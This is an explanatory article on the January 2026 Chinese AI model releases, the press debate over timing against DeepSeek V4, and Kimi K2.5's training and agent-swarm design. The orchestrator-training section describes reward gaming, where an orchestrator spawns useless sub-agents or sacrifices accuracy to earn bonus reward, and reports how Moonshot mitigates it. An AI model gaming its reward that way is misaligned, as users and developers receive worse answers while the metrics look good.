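# The Chinese AI model releases of January 2026: Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and their rivals

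## The companies, the models and the order of events

Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking are large language models, AI systems that read and produce text, from two Chinese companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, announced Qwen3-Max-Thinking on Monday 26 January 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup partly owned by Alibaba, released Kimi K2.5 the next day. Other Chinese developers had released new models in the preceding weeks, and the industry was waiting for the next one from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caused technology shares to fall a year earlier.

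Only some of these models are open. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and run it without Moonshot's involvement, but Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max-Thinking on its own servers and offered access only through its chat service and API.

Both models now have successors. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times that of K2.5. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November.

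### Five developers

Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team has released language models since April 2023, most of them free to download. In *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*, Song cites January 2026 figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that put Qwen ahead of Meta's Llama family, with more than 200,000 derivative models and over a billion downloads. Alibaba was also speeding up a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about US$55 billion) on AI infrastructure.

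Moonshot is far smaller, with about 300 employees in 2026. Yang Zhilin, who had worked on AI at Google and Meta, founded it in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. Its chatbot, Kimi, came out that October and could take in 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. The company sells subscriptions to the chatbot and offers its models to businesses, but it trailed its rivals Zhipu and MiniMax in commercialisation, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Star, *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model ahead of DeepSeek release*.

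Alibaba both invests in Moonshot and competes with it. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) records an investment of about US$0.8 billion for roughly 36% of Moonshot. That percentage is probably lower now, since Moonshot has sold shares to other investors in later rounds. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Alibaba took part in a US$500 million round in December 2025, a month before it launched a model that competes with Moonshot's.

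Alibaba had also invested in Zhipu in 2023 and in MiniMax in 2024. Zhipu, which has called itself Z.ai abroad since July 2025, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. Former computer vision researchers from SenseTime started Shanghai-based MiniMax in December 2021. It is known for consumer products such as the character app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

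DeepSeek is outside this network of shareholdings. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in July 2023. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, owned and financed it, so it had less need than the others to time a release to suit outside investors.

### What the terms mean

A language model is a program that processes text using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's app or paid interface, so the owner can change or withdraw it.

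Companies and reporters often write "open-source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. Moonshot AI, for example, called Kimi K2.5 the most powerful open-source model to date in its announcement. The company released the trained weights but not the training data, and in the licence it asks the largest commercial users to display the model's name.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers charge by the token and also use tokens to measure training. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model underneath K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on about 15 trillion more, of text and images combined, to make K2.5. The model takes in images as tokens too. Song reports Alibaba's figure of more than 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These totals are a poor guide to quality, which also depends on what the data contained and on the training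 that followed.

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. According to the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. It does this by activating only eight of its 384 small sub-networks, called "experts".

This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be available. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, noted that the download was 595 gigabytes and expected that running it at home would take something like two Mac Studio computers at $10,000 each. Most people who use an open-weight model of this size therefore still rent it from a company with the right hardware, though they can choose which company, which they can't do with a proprietary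 model.

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This approach, which developers also call thinking mode, tends to help with mathematics, programming and other problems that need several steps, but it costs more because of the extra tokens. K2.5 offers both an instant mode and a thinking mode. Alibaba also combined the two in the January version of Qwen3-Max.

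Developers produce much of this behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. Mathematics and competition programming suit this method because software can check the answers, but nobody can check a research report in the same way. In its *Kimi K2* announcement, Moonshot AI said that the model grades its own work on such tasks against written criteria, while results from the checkable tasks continually correct its grading.

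An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as search or a code interpreter. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, Kimi K2 planned a concert trip to London through 17 tool calls, including ones for a calendar, email, flights and restaurant bookings. K2.5 can also divide a task among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the work and starts up to 100 sub-agents, which do the parts at the same time and can make up to 1,500 tool calls between them. Moonshot gives these figures as maximums, not as typical use.

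### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K2.5

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The company's reported training costs were very low by American standards. Within a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On 27 January, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, nearly US$600 billion, as investors questioned whether advanced AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

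R1 also disrupted competition among Chinese developers. According to The Star, many smaller companies then struggled to keep up with technical upgrades and raise money. Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, on the same day as R1. Its Kimi chatbot fell from third in monthly users in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to one tracker. DeepSeek's rise is a likely reason for the fall, but hardly the only one, since much larger companies were also promoting their chatbots.

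Moonshot's recovery began in July 2025 with Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It was built to work as an agent, but it answered without long reasoning and could not process images. The company wrote at the time that it planned to add both. Kimi K2 Thinking added reasoning on 6 November. Willison (2025) reported in *Kimi K2 Thinking* that it was the same size as K2, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025).

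K2 Thinking attracted attention well beyond China. In *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025) compared its reception with DeepSeek's breakthrough. She noted that the model ranked second on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ahead of the latest models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Moonshot therefore entered 2026 as a leading developer by at least one outside measure, even if its business lagged.

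K2.5 followed twelve weeks later and added vision, the other missing ability. Competition with DeepSeek may have influenced the week Moonshot chose for the release, but it cannot explain why the model exists. Moonshot had announced the main additions half a year earlier, and K2.5 was trained on a further 15 trillion tokens, which nobody can arrange at a few days' notice.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking was an upgrade to Qwen3-Max, a proprietary model that Alibaba had introduced in September 2025 as its largest. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* described Qwen3-Max's weights as closed, while Qwen3-VL, a sibling that handles images, had open ones. Alibaba kept the weights of its top models closed for some time after the January release. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* treats closed weights as the rule for top-tier Qwen models since late 2025.

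### December 2025 to February 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot raises US$500 million from investors including Alibaba and IDG Capital. Zhipu releases GLM-4.7. |
| 8 January 2026 | Zhipu's shares start trading in Hong Kong. MiniMax lists there in the same month. |
| January | Zhipu releases GLM-Image, an image generator that it describes as the first in China trained entirely on domestic chips. |
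| 23 January | Alibaba takes the snapshot of Qwen3-Max that it will release as Qwen3-Max-Thinking. |
| 26 January | Alibaba announces Qwen3-Max-Thinking. |
| 27 January | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5 and a programming tool, Kimi Code. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, announces a spatial perception model for robots. |
| 2 February | Moonshot publishes the technical report on K2.5. |
| 12 February | Zhipu releases GLM-5. |

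DeepSeek's own next major model, V4, does not appear in the table because it came only on 24 April.

Accounts of Qwen3-Max-Thinking give three dates for its release. The earliest, 23 January, comes from the name that programmers use to call the model, which Alibaba Cloud lists as qwen3-max-2026-01-23. Developers often put a date on a snapshot, or frozen copy, of a model so that a customer's software keeps calling the same version after an update. Vercel, a hosting company that offers access to the model, confirms that the release is based on a snapshot from 23 January. The date therefore identifies the version of the model and is not evidence that anyone outside Alibaba could use it that day.

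The public announcement came on 26 January. TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, reproduces the Qwen team's post on X under that date. Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026) and the Bloomberg story give the same date.

The evidence for 27 January is weaker. Tiger Brokers' *Alibaba Officially Launches! Qwen's Most Powerful Model Has Arrived* places the unveiling on that morning and cites a message from Alibaba Cloud's WeChat account. But Song reports that Alibaba released the model late on Monday, so a notice on Tuesday morning would have been the first that many Chinese readers saw. Most likely, the model dates from 23 January, the launch from the evening of 26 January and some of the domestic publicity from the following day.

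Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* product page gives 27 January as the official release date, and Willison wrote about the model the same day. This was four days after the date stamped on Alibaba's model and one day after Alibaba's announcement.

The two models came out one day apart, too close together for either to have been a technical reply to the other. The companies' own comparisons also suggest that neither was a reply. Alibaba's table of results leaves out Moonshot's models, and Moonshot did not test K2.5 against Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Both companies compared their models with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and, as the main Chinese rival, DeepSeek's V3.2.

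## Why the releases came together: press reports on DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers

Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot was responding to the other's release, so reporters looked for a reason both might have hurried. Some wrote that Chinese developers wanted to release their models before DeepSeek's next major one. Others pointed to the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, since many Chinese technology companies use the holiday as a deadline for new products. The two explanations are hard to separate because the press expected DeepSeek's model around the holiday.

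### The signs of a new DeepSeek model

In a 27 January story published by The Star, Bloomberg described the past month's launches as "a rush by China's biggest AI players" to get in ahead of DeepSeek. Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek had teased a major release, published papers by senior staff, including Liang Wenfeng, and posted code on GitHub, a software-sharing site. Bloomberg quoted no announcement from DeepSeek.

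A more specific forecast had appeared on 9 January in The Information, a technology news site. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that DeepSeek would release V4, a flagship model with strong coding ability, in mid-February, according to a Reuters summary on the site of the broadcaster CGTN (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Alibaba and Moonshot therefore had more than two weeks to take the forecast into account before they released their own models.

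Two DeepSeek papers from those weeks on the internal design of language models, both co-written by Liang, added to the speculation. In most models, each layer adds its result to a signal that runs from the first layer to the last. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proposal to widen that signal into several parallel streams, which the model learns to mix. Repeated mixing can amplify the signal until training becomes unstable. To address this, the paper allows only mixing tables of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1, so that a step can average the streams but cannot amplify them.

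*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory module called Engram. The model uses the last few tokens to look up a stored entry, such as one for a well-known name or a stock phrase, instead of using several layers to work it out again.

Code on GitHub was a more direct sign of a new DeepSeek model. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported 28 mentions of an unknown "MODEL1" across 114 files of FlashMLA, a DeepSeek software library that speeds up part of a model's calculations. TechNode (2026) added that MODEL1 appeared alongside the label for DeepSeek V3.2 and differed from it in how it stored and processed earlier text, which suggested a new design rather than an update.

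DeepSeek's later technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), largely supports these readings. V4 uses the method from the *mHC* paper, with four parallel streams. It also stores earlier text in compressed form and reads only part of it, so MODEL1 was probably V4. V4 does not include Engram, and DeepSeek mentions that kind of memory only as a direction for future work.

The papers and the code were good evidence that DeepSeek was building a new model, but poor evidence of when it would appear, since MODEL1 was visible three months before V4 came out. Code is sometimes a better guide to release dates. Baptista (2026) noted in *A year on from DeepSeek shock*, a Reuters article of 12 February, that Alibaba's developers had submitted support code for "upcoming Qwen 3.5 series models" to Hugging Face earlier that month, and Qwen3.5 followed on 16 February. The difference is probably that users need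 support code on launch day, whereas a developer may work on a library like FlashMLA long before it has a finished model.

### DeepSeek V4, ten weeks late

Not everyone expected V4 in February. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* cited a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek was planning only a smaller update. According to one source, DeepSeek's next major model would have a trillion parameters, and the model's growing size had delayed training. Open Source For You's *Festival-Timed AI Releases Push China’s Open Source Models Into The Fast Lane* also predicted only a minor update to V3 that season. Both articles appeared after Kimi K2.5 was released, so they cannot have influenced the January launches.

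The forecasts shifted again in March, when TechNode (2026) cited a Financial Times report that V4 was days away. The table compares the main predictions with what DeepSeek did.

| Date of report | Prediction | Stated basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | V4 in mid-February | The Information: people familiar with the matter | About ten weeks too early |
| Late January or early February | A smaller update only; the trillion-parameter model delayed | South China Morning Post, via The Decoder: one source | Right about the delay |
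| 2 March | V4 that week, generating text, images and video | Financial Times, via TechNode: people familiar with the matter | More than seven weeks too early, and wrong about images and video |
| 3 April | V4 in the next few weeks, able to run on Huawei chips | The Information: people who knew of large chip orders | Right: V4 came three weeks later |

In February, DeepSeek raised the amount of text its chatbot could handle at once from 128,000 tokens to one million. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, took this limited test as a hint of a significant upgrade. The newsletter ChinaTalk suggested in *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) that users might already be trying V4, but noted that DeepSeek had published nothing official by 18 February. The release list accompanying DeepSeek's V4 notice has no entry between V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4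 on 24 April 2026.

In that notice, DeepSeek (2026) presented V4 as a preview and published the weights of two mixture-of-experts models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can take in a million tokens, the length of several long books, in a single request.

Most of the technical work went into reducing the computation and memory that such long inputs require. A language model stores a record of the text it has already processed and normally uses all of it for each new token. V4 shortens that record in two ways, in alternating layers. Some layers condense the entries for every four tokens into one and use only the most relevant condensed entries. The others condense the entries for every 128 tokens into one and use all the condensed entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, at a length of a million tokens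 V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and a tenth of the memory for the record.

V4 did not handle images, which Kimi K2.5 had done since January. DeepSeek wrote that it was still working on that ability.

It is uncertain why V4 took until April. DeepSeek reports "notable instability challenges" in training. The model's error would jump suddenly, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. This fits the South China Morning Post's account of slow training, although DeepSeek describes such problems as usual for mixture-of-experts models of this size. Before the release, analysts who spoke to the news agency AFP suspected that hardware was the cause. In eNCA's *Waiting for DeepSeek*, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that moving from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones would require "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. DeepSeek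 did use Huawei's Ascend chips in training V4, according to Fortune (2026), but that does not establish how much time the change added.

V4 affected markets less than R1 did. Fortune reported that the largest early moves were in the shares of other Chinese companies. Shares of SMIC, which makes the Ascend chips, rose 10%.

V4-Pro, the model that the industry was waiting for in January, was also DeepSeek's main model for less than five months. It left its preview stage on 13 August, and Willison noted that DeepSeek published the weights of that version too. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model that also handles images. Four days later it began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready.

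### The Lunar New Year deadline

Companies have two practical reasons to release models before the holiday. Staff go home for the break, so anything unfinished has to wait until they return. Much of the country is also off work and on its phones, and ChinaTalk wrote that companies treat the date "like a product-launch deadline" for this reason.

The largest companies spent heavily to win users. ChinaTalk puts the promotions at 3 billion yuan for Alibaba's Qwen app, 1 billion for Tencent's Yuanbao and 500 million for Baidu's Wenxin. Alibaba used coupons to get people to shop through its chatbot, and counted more than 120 million orders between 6 and 11 February, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the main sponsor of the state broadcaster's New Year gala and gave robots and smartwatches to users of its Doubao chatbot, according to a Bloomberg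 report in The Star, *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026).

This spending shows how much the companies valued the holiday for their consumer apps, but it is weaker evidence about models for programmers and businesses. Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 with a programming tool, and many of the developers it hoped to attract live abroad, where the Chinese holiday makes little difference. The dates don't fit the holiday closely either, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking and K2.5 came out three weeks before the New Year, and Alibaba had another model ready for the eve of the holiday.

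Accounts differ on whether a rush of releases before the holiday is normal. The newsletter Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) describes these weeks as usually quiet, a time when companies review the past year and let employees rest. On that view, the 2026 launches need a special explanation, and the newsletter attributes them to the rumours about V4.

The previous year's releases support ChinaTalk's view more than this one. Shortly before the 2025 holiday, Fortune (2025) listed several recent Chinese models, including a series from MiniMax. Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC told the magazine that it was "hard to say if they timed it for Chinese New Year" and suggested that China also wanted to respond to new American investment in AI. But one earlier year is weak evidence, and R1 had prompted some of those releases. Reuters describes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, from the same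 period, as a response to DeepSeek.

Some launches would have fallen close together without either cause, because several companies release models every few months. Zhipu, for example, released GLM-4.6 in September, GLM-4.7 in December and GLM-5 in February. Recode China AI also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released important models in February 2026, and none of them had a Lunar New Year deadline.

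### What Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba released

Two of the products in Bloomberg's January "rush", Ant Group's perception model for robots and Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image, were not language models. GLM-Image would hardly have competed with a DeepSeek model for programming. It attracted attention mainly because of the hardware used to train it. Zhipu says it did all the training on Chinese chips, which eNCA reported were Huawei's. If the claim is correct, it matters because training takes far more computing power than running a finished model, and American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

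Zhipu did not make the same claim for GLM-5, its main language model. According to Reuters, the company said in its press release that it had used Chinese chips for inference, or running the model after training. It named Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin as suppliers.

GLM-5 came out on 11 February. Bloomberg and ChinaTalk give the 12th, but Reuters reported the release from Beijing on the 11th, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) also gives that date. Zhipu had already offered the model under the name Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and revealed its identity only after programmers had praised it.

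The open-weight model has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for the previous generation. Although Zhipu was supposedly racing DeepSeek, it adopted a published method for reading long texts selectively that DeepSeek had introduced in V3.2.

Zhipu aimed GLM-5 at software developers who want an agent to plan, write and correct programs over many steps. Most of Zhipu's revenue came from customers in China, often for custom-built systems, and it hoped to sell more standard services abroad. Demand was so strong that the company raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% that week. Use then exceeded the company's computing capacity, and some customers had to wait.

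MiniMax put M2.5 on its overseas website on the evening of 11 February, within hours of GLM-5's release. M2.5 is also an open-weight model, and it upgrades M2.1 for programming and office work such as Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations. MiniMax competed on price, advertising an hour of continuous output at 100 tokens per second for one dollar. It also said that M2.5 wrote 80% of the company's newly added code, a claim Recode China AI called either the most confident or "the most audacious" of the season.

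Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on Monday 16 February, Chinese New Year's Eve. The main version, Qwen3.5-Plus, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Alibaba trained it on text and images together, having previously kept a separate series for each. Recode China AI counts it among the open-weight models, unlike Qwen3-Max-Thinking, released three weeks earlier. Alibaba described it as built for agents. At moderate text lengths it produced output more than eight times as fast as Qwen3-Max, which made it practical for agents that work through many steps. In mainland China, Alibaba charged 0.8 yuan (about 12 US cents) per million input tokens.

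### Unnamed sources and motives

Bloomberg reported in January that companies were rushing to release models before DeepSeek, but it cited no source for this. The story did cite unnamed sources on Moonshot's funding. On 12 February The Star carried another Bloomberg story, again without a source for the claim, saying that companies were hurrying out products "to preempt an expected release from DeepSeek". Reuters, in an overview that Gulf Times published two days later, wrote that rivals hoped to steal the spotlight or at least avoid another surprise. Recode China AI was the most definite, writing that the timing "wasn't coincidental", and based this on the dates and the rumours. These accounts agree, but they all draw on the same public events, so their agreement adds little evidence.

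The unnamed sources in the forecasts described what DeepSeek planned to do. Such sources can be useful. The South China Morning Post's report was right about the delay at DeepSeek and that Zhipu and MiniMax would release models within two weeks, although it wrongly called MiniMax's model M2.2. But training problems can upset a plan after a source has described it, so the missed dates in February and March do not show that anyone lied.

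V4's late arrival does not disprove the idea of a race, because executives at Moonshot or Alibaba would have acted on what they believed in January. At that point, the latest public forecast still put V4's release in mid-February. Executives who took it seriously had a reason to release a finished model some days earlier. They would have had the same reason if they cared only about the holiday, or about investors, whom Moonshot was courting at the time.

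A reporter would need a source who helped choose the date, or a schedule showing when it changed, to tell these motives apart. None of the reports includes either, or quotes anyone at Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax on why a model came out when it did. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not respond when Baptista asked for comment in February, and AFP got no comment from them in April. DeepSeek came closest to addressing the speculation in its V4 notice, where it asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company but gave no reason for the date.

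## How Kimi K2.5 was trained and how it runs many agents at once

Six days after launching Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI published a technical report on the two main changes since Kimi K2. The company had trained the model further on text and images together, and had taught it to run an "agent swarm", in which one copy of the model divides a task among many others. The report describes the training data only by category and leaves out the number of chips and the cost.

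### A text model with an image encoder

K2.5 has three parts. The largest by far is the language model from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts. An encoder called MoonViT-3D turns images and video into lists of numbers, and a small network converts those lists into a form that the language model can process in the same sequence as text. The encoder has only 400 million parameters, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article on the release. The whole model can take in 256,000 tokens at once, about a quarter of what DeepSeek V4 allowed three months later.

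The encoder works on small patches of an image at its original resolution. For video, it processes four consecutive frames together and averages the results for each patch, so the same number of tokens covers a video four times as long.

Moonshot built the model in three stages. It first paired the encoder with a much smaller language model and trained the encoder to caption images and videos, using about a trillion tokens. A brief extra step then adjusted only the connecting network to fit K2. In the second and longest stage, Moonshot took a copy of K2 saved near the end of its original training and trained it together with the encoder on 15 trillion tokens of text and images, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The last stage used another 700 billion tokens of higher-quality material and lengthened the sequences to 262,144 tokens, which gave the model its long context.

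The new text included a larger share of programming material than K2's, such as whole code repositories and records of code reviews. Moonshot also added screenshots paired with the code that produces them. These pairs probably helped K2.5 rebuild a website from a video of it in one of the company's launch demonstrations. Moonshot trained K2.5 on Nvidia H800 chips, whereas Zhipu claimed to have used only Chinese hardware for GLM-Image.

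### When to add the images

Developers often train a language model on text first and add images late, in large amounts. Moonshot AI tested this approach by training models on three schedules, each with the same total number of image tokens and of text tokens. Images made up 10% of the tokens throughout training, 20% in the second half only, or 50% in the last fifth only.

| Images start | Share from then on | Image knowledge | Image reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
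|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The early schedule did best on everything except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. Its lead over the late schedule was 4.8 points in image reasoning but only 0.8 in code. Moonshot also found that text scores dropped when it introduced images midway or late, then gradually recovered. The company says this happens because a sudden change in the data disturbs what the model has already learned about language.

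The larger gaps are good evidence against adding images late. The smaller ones could be chance, since Moonshot gives no margins of error. Timing and share also changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

K2.5 followed the early schedule only in part, because the K2 model it was built on had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text before Moonshot added images. Across both rounds of training, images arrived about halfway through, as in the middle row of the table. The experiment still supports Moonshot's decision to keep the image share low and constant during the second round.

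### Fine-tuning on text, then practice on images

After this general training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Moonshot produced the examples with K2, K2 Thinking and specialised in-house models, and used human annotators and several rounds of checking. All the examples were text, an approach the company calls "zero-vision" fine-tuning. It expected the model to apply what it learned to images.

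Computer code linked the two. In the examples, any operation on an image was written as a short Python program, and the model later wrote similar programs for real images. In one demonstration, a user asked K2.5 to guide an ant through a picture of a maze. The model converted the picture to black and white, marked the two ends and ran a standard path-finding algorithm, which returned a route of 3,288 points.

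Moonshot made this choice partly because good text examples are plentiful, while worked examples with images are scarce and tend to cover only simple operations such as cropping. In preliminary experiments, adding image examples made the model much worse at visual tasks that require tools. Moonshot gives no scores for this comparison and suggests that its image examples may not have been good enough, so the decline may be due more to the data than to the method.

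After fine-tuning on text alone, the model sometimes ignored the picture. Moonshot corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that the model could not solve without looking at the image, such as finding and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems that depend on a diagram. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

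This practice on images also raised scores on text-only tests. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 84.7 to 86.4. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 84.3 to 86.4, and LongBench v2, a test on long documents, from 56.7 to 58.9. Moonshot thinks counting and reading from images made the model more certain on text questions that call for similar skills.

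That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison model given the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text only, so the gains could come from extra training of any kind. The scores do show that learning to use images did not make the model worse at text, which had been the usual worry.

In the later stages, Moonshot mixed text and image problems and grouped them by skill, such as reasoning or programming. It also tried to shorten the model's reasoning. A model trained with a fixed limit on length tends to be unable to use more tokens when a hard problem needs them, so Moonshot's method, called Toggle, alternates between two phases. In one, an answer to a problem that the model usually solves is rewarded only if it stays within a token budget, which Moonshot sets from the lengths of earlier correct answers. In the other, this budget does not apply.

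When Moonshot tried Toggle on K2 Thinking, output fell by 25 to 30% with little effect on scores. K2.5 averaged 25,000 tokens per problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking and 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### How the swarm handles a task

The orchestrator receives the user's request. It has the usual tools for searching the web, opening pages and running code, plus two more. The first creates a sub-agent with a name and written instructions about its role. The second gives a sub-agent a task. The orchestrator can assign many tasks at once, and the sub-agents work at the same time, each with its own tools. When a sub-agent finishes, it sends back a single message. The orchestrator reads the messages and either starts another group or writes the final answer.

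In Moonshot's longest example, K2.5 was asked to analyse a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, with 24 hours of play in 32 video files. K2.5 listed the files, checked their sizes and started one sub-agent for each. Each sub-agent extracted frames, noted the main events and saved its findings. The orchestrator read the results, started nine more sub-agents to make short clips, and built a web page with a timeline. No programmer had specified the roles or the number of sub-agents in advance.

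Dividing the work saves time and lets the model handle more material. A single agent keeps every page it has read in its context, which eventually fills up. In a swarm, each sub-agent has its own context and passes only its conclusions to the orchestrator. But the orchestrator doesn't receive the material behind those conclusions, so it may miss a sub-agent's mistake.

At launch, Moonshot AI offered the swarm on its website as a test version, with free credits for users on its more expensive plans. The downloadable model can orchestrate sub-agents, but anyone running it also needs software that starts them and carries their messages. The technical report includes the definitions of the two special tools and the instructions Moonshot gave the orchestrator, which makes such software easier to write.

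### Training the orchestrator

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach K2.5 when to start sub-agents and what work to give them, because having the tools to divide work does not make a model good at it. It trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents were frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. First, the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their part well, so training them all on it would sometimes reinforce poor work and discourage good work. Second, if the sub-agents changed during training, the orchestrator would have to keep adjusting to them. With frozen sub-agents, it can treat their messages as outside information, like web search results. Moonshot also reduced computation by starting with small models as sub-agents and moving to larger ones later.

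The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finish + performance

The performance term measures how well the swarm solved the whole task. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and the finish term rewards it when those sub-agents complete their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the parallel and finish terms count.

Each extra term guards against a different failure. The first, which Moonshot calls serial collapse, occurs when an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating often does better by working alone, so it stops delegating and never gets the practice it needs. The parallel term counters this by rewarding delegation. But that bonus can lead to the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The finish term makes this less rewarding,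 because sub-agents are less likely to complete meaningless or impossible assignments.

Moonshot gradually reduces the bonus weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. If the bonuses remained, the orchestrator could learn to sacrifice some accuracy to earn more of them, and users gain nothing from extra sub-agents unless the answer improves. By the end of training, the reward depends only on performance, so the orchestrator should keep delegating only where that helps.

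Outsiders cannot check how well this works. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that Moonshot has not published enough about its data, settings and comparison runs for anyone to repeat the training. For example, Moonshot does not disclose how quickly the two bonuses fade or the exact formula for the parallel term. Zhang reads this term as a reward for real speed gains over a single agent, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", which suggests a reward for starting sub-agents at all. Moonshot's label fits better with its concern about spurious parallelism, since useless sub-agents would earn nothing if the term rewarded only real speed gains.

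Zhang's survey also suggests why the bonus may be needed early in training. Training has to compare attempts with and without sub-agents at similar points in a task to determine whether delegation helped, and an orchestrator that always works alone never produces attempts with sub-agents. Academic researchers have used a similar incentive. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a reward that combines accuracy, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency. The diversity part compares the number of tool calls in each round with a threshold for parallel work.

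Moonshot also pushed K2.5 towards delegation by writing practice tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, reading long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts contained no instruction to use sub-agents. During training, both accuracy and the average number of sub-agents working at once rose steadily. This is evidence that the orchestrator learned to divide such tasks, but it doesn't show how well K2.5 judges whether to divide ordinary requests, many of which don't need it.

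### Critical steps

Moonshot needed a way to measure time that took parallel work into account. Counting every step would make a swarm look slow, since ten sub-agents taking ten steps each would count the same as one agent taking a hundred. The company instead counts critical steps, an idea borrowed from the planning of parallel computation. It divides a run into stages, in each of which the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents. A stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

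critical steps = Σₜ [ main(t) + maxᵢ sub(i, t) ]

Here main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and sub(i, t) is the number sub-agent i takes in that stage. The formula takes the largest sub-agent step count in each stage and adds up the stages.

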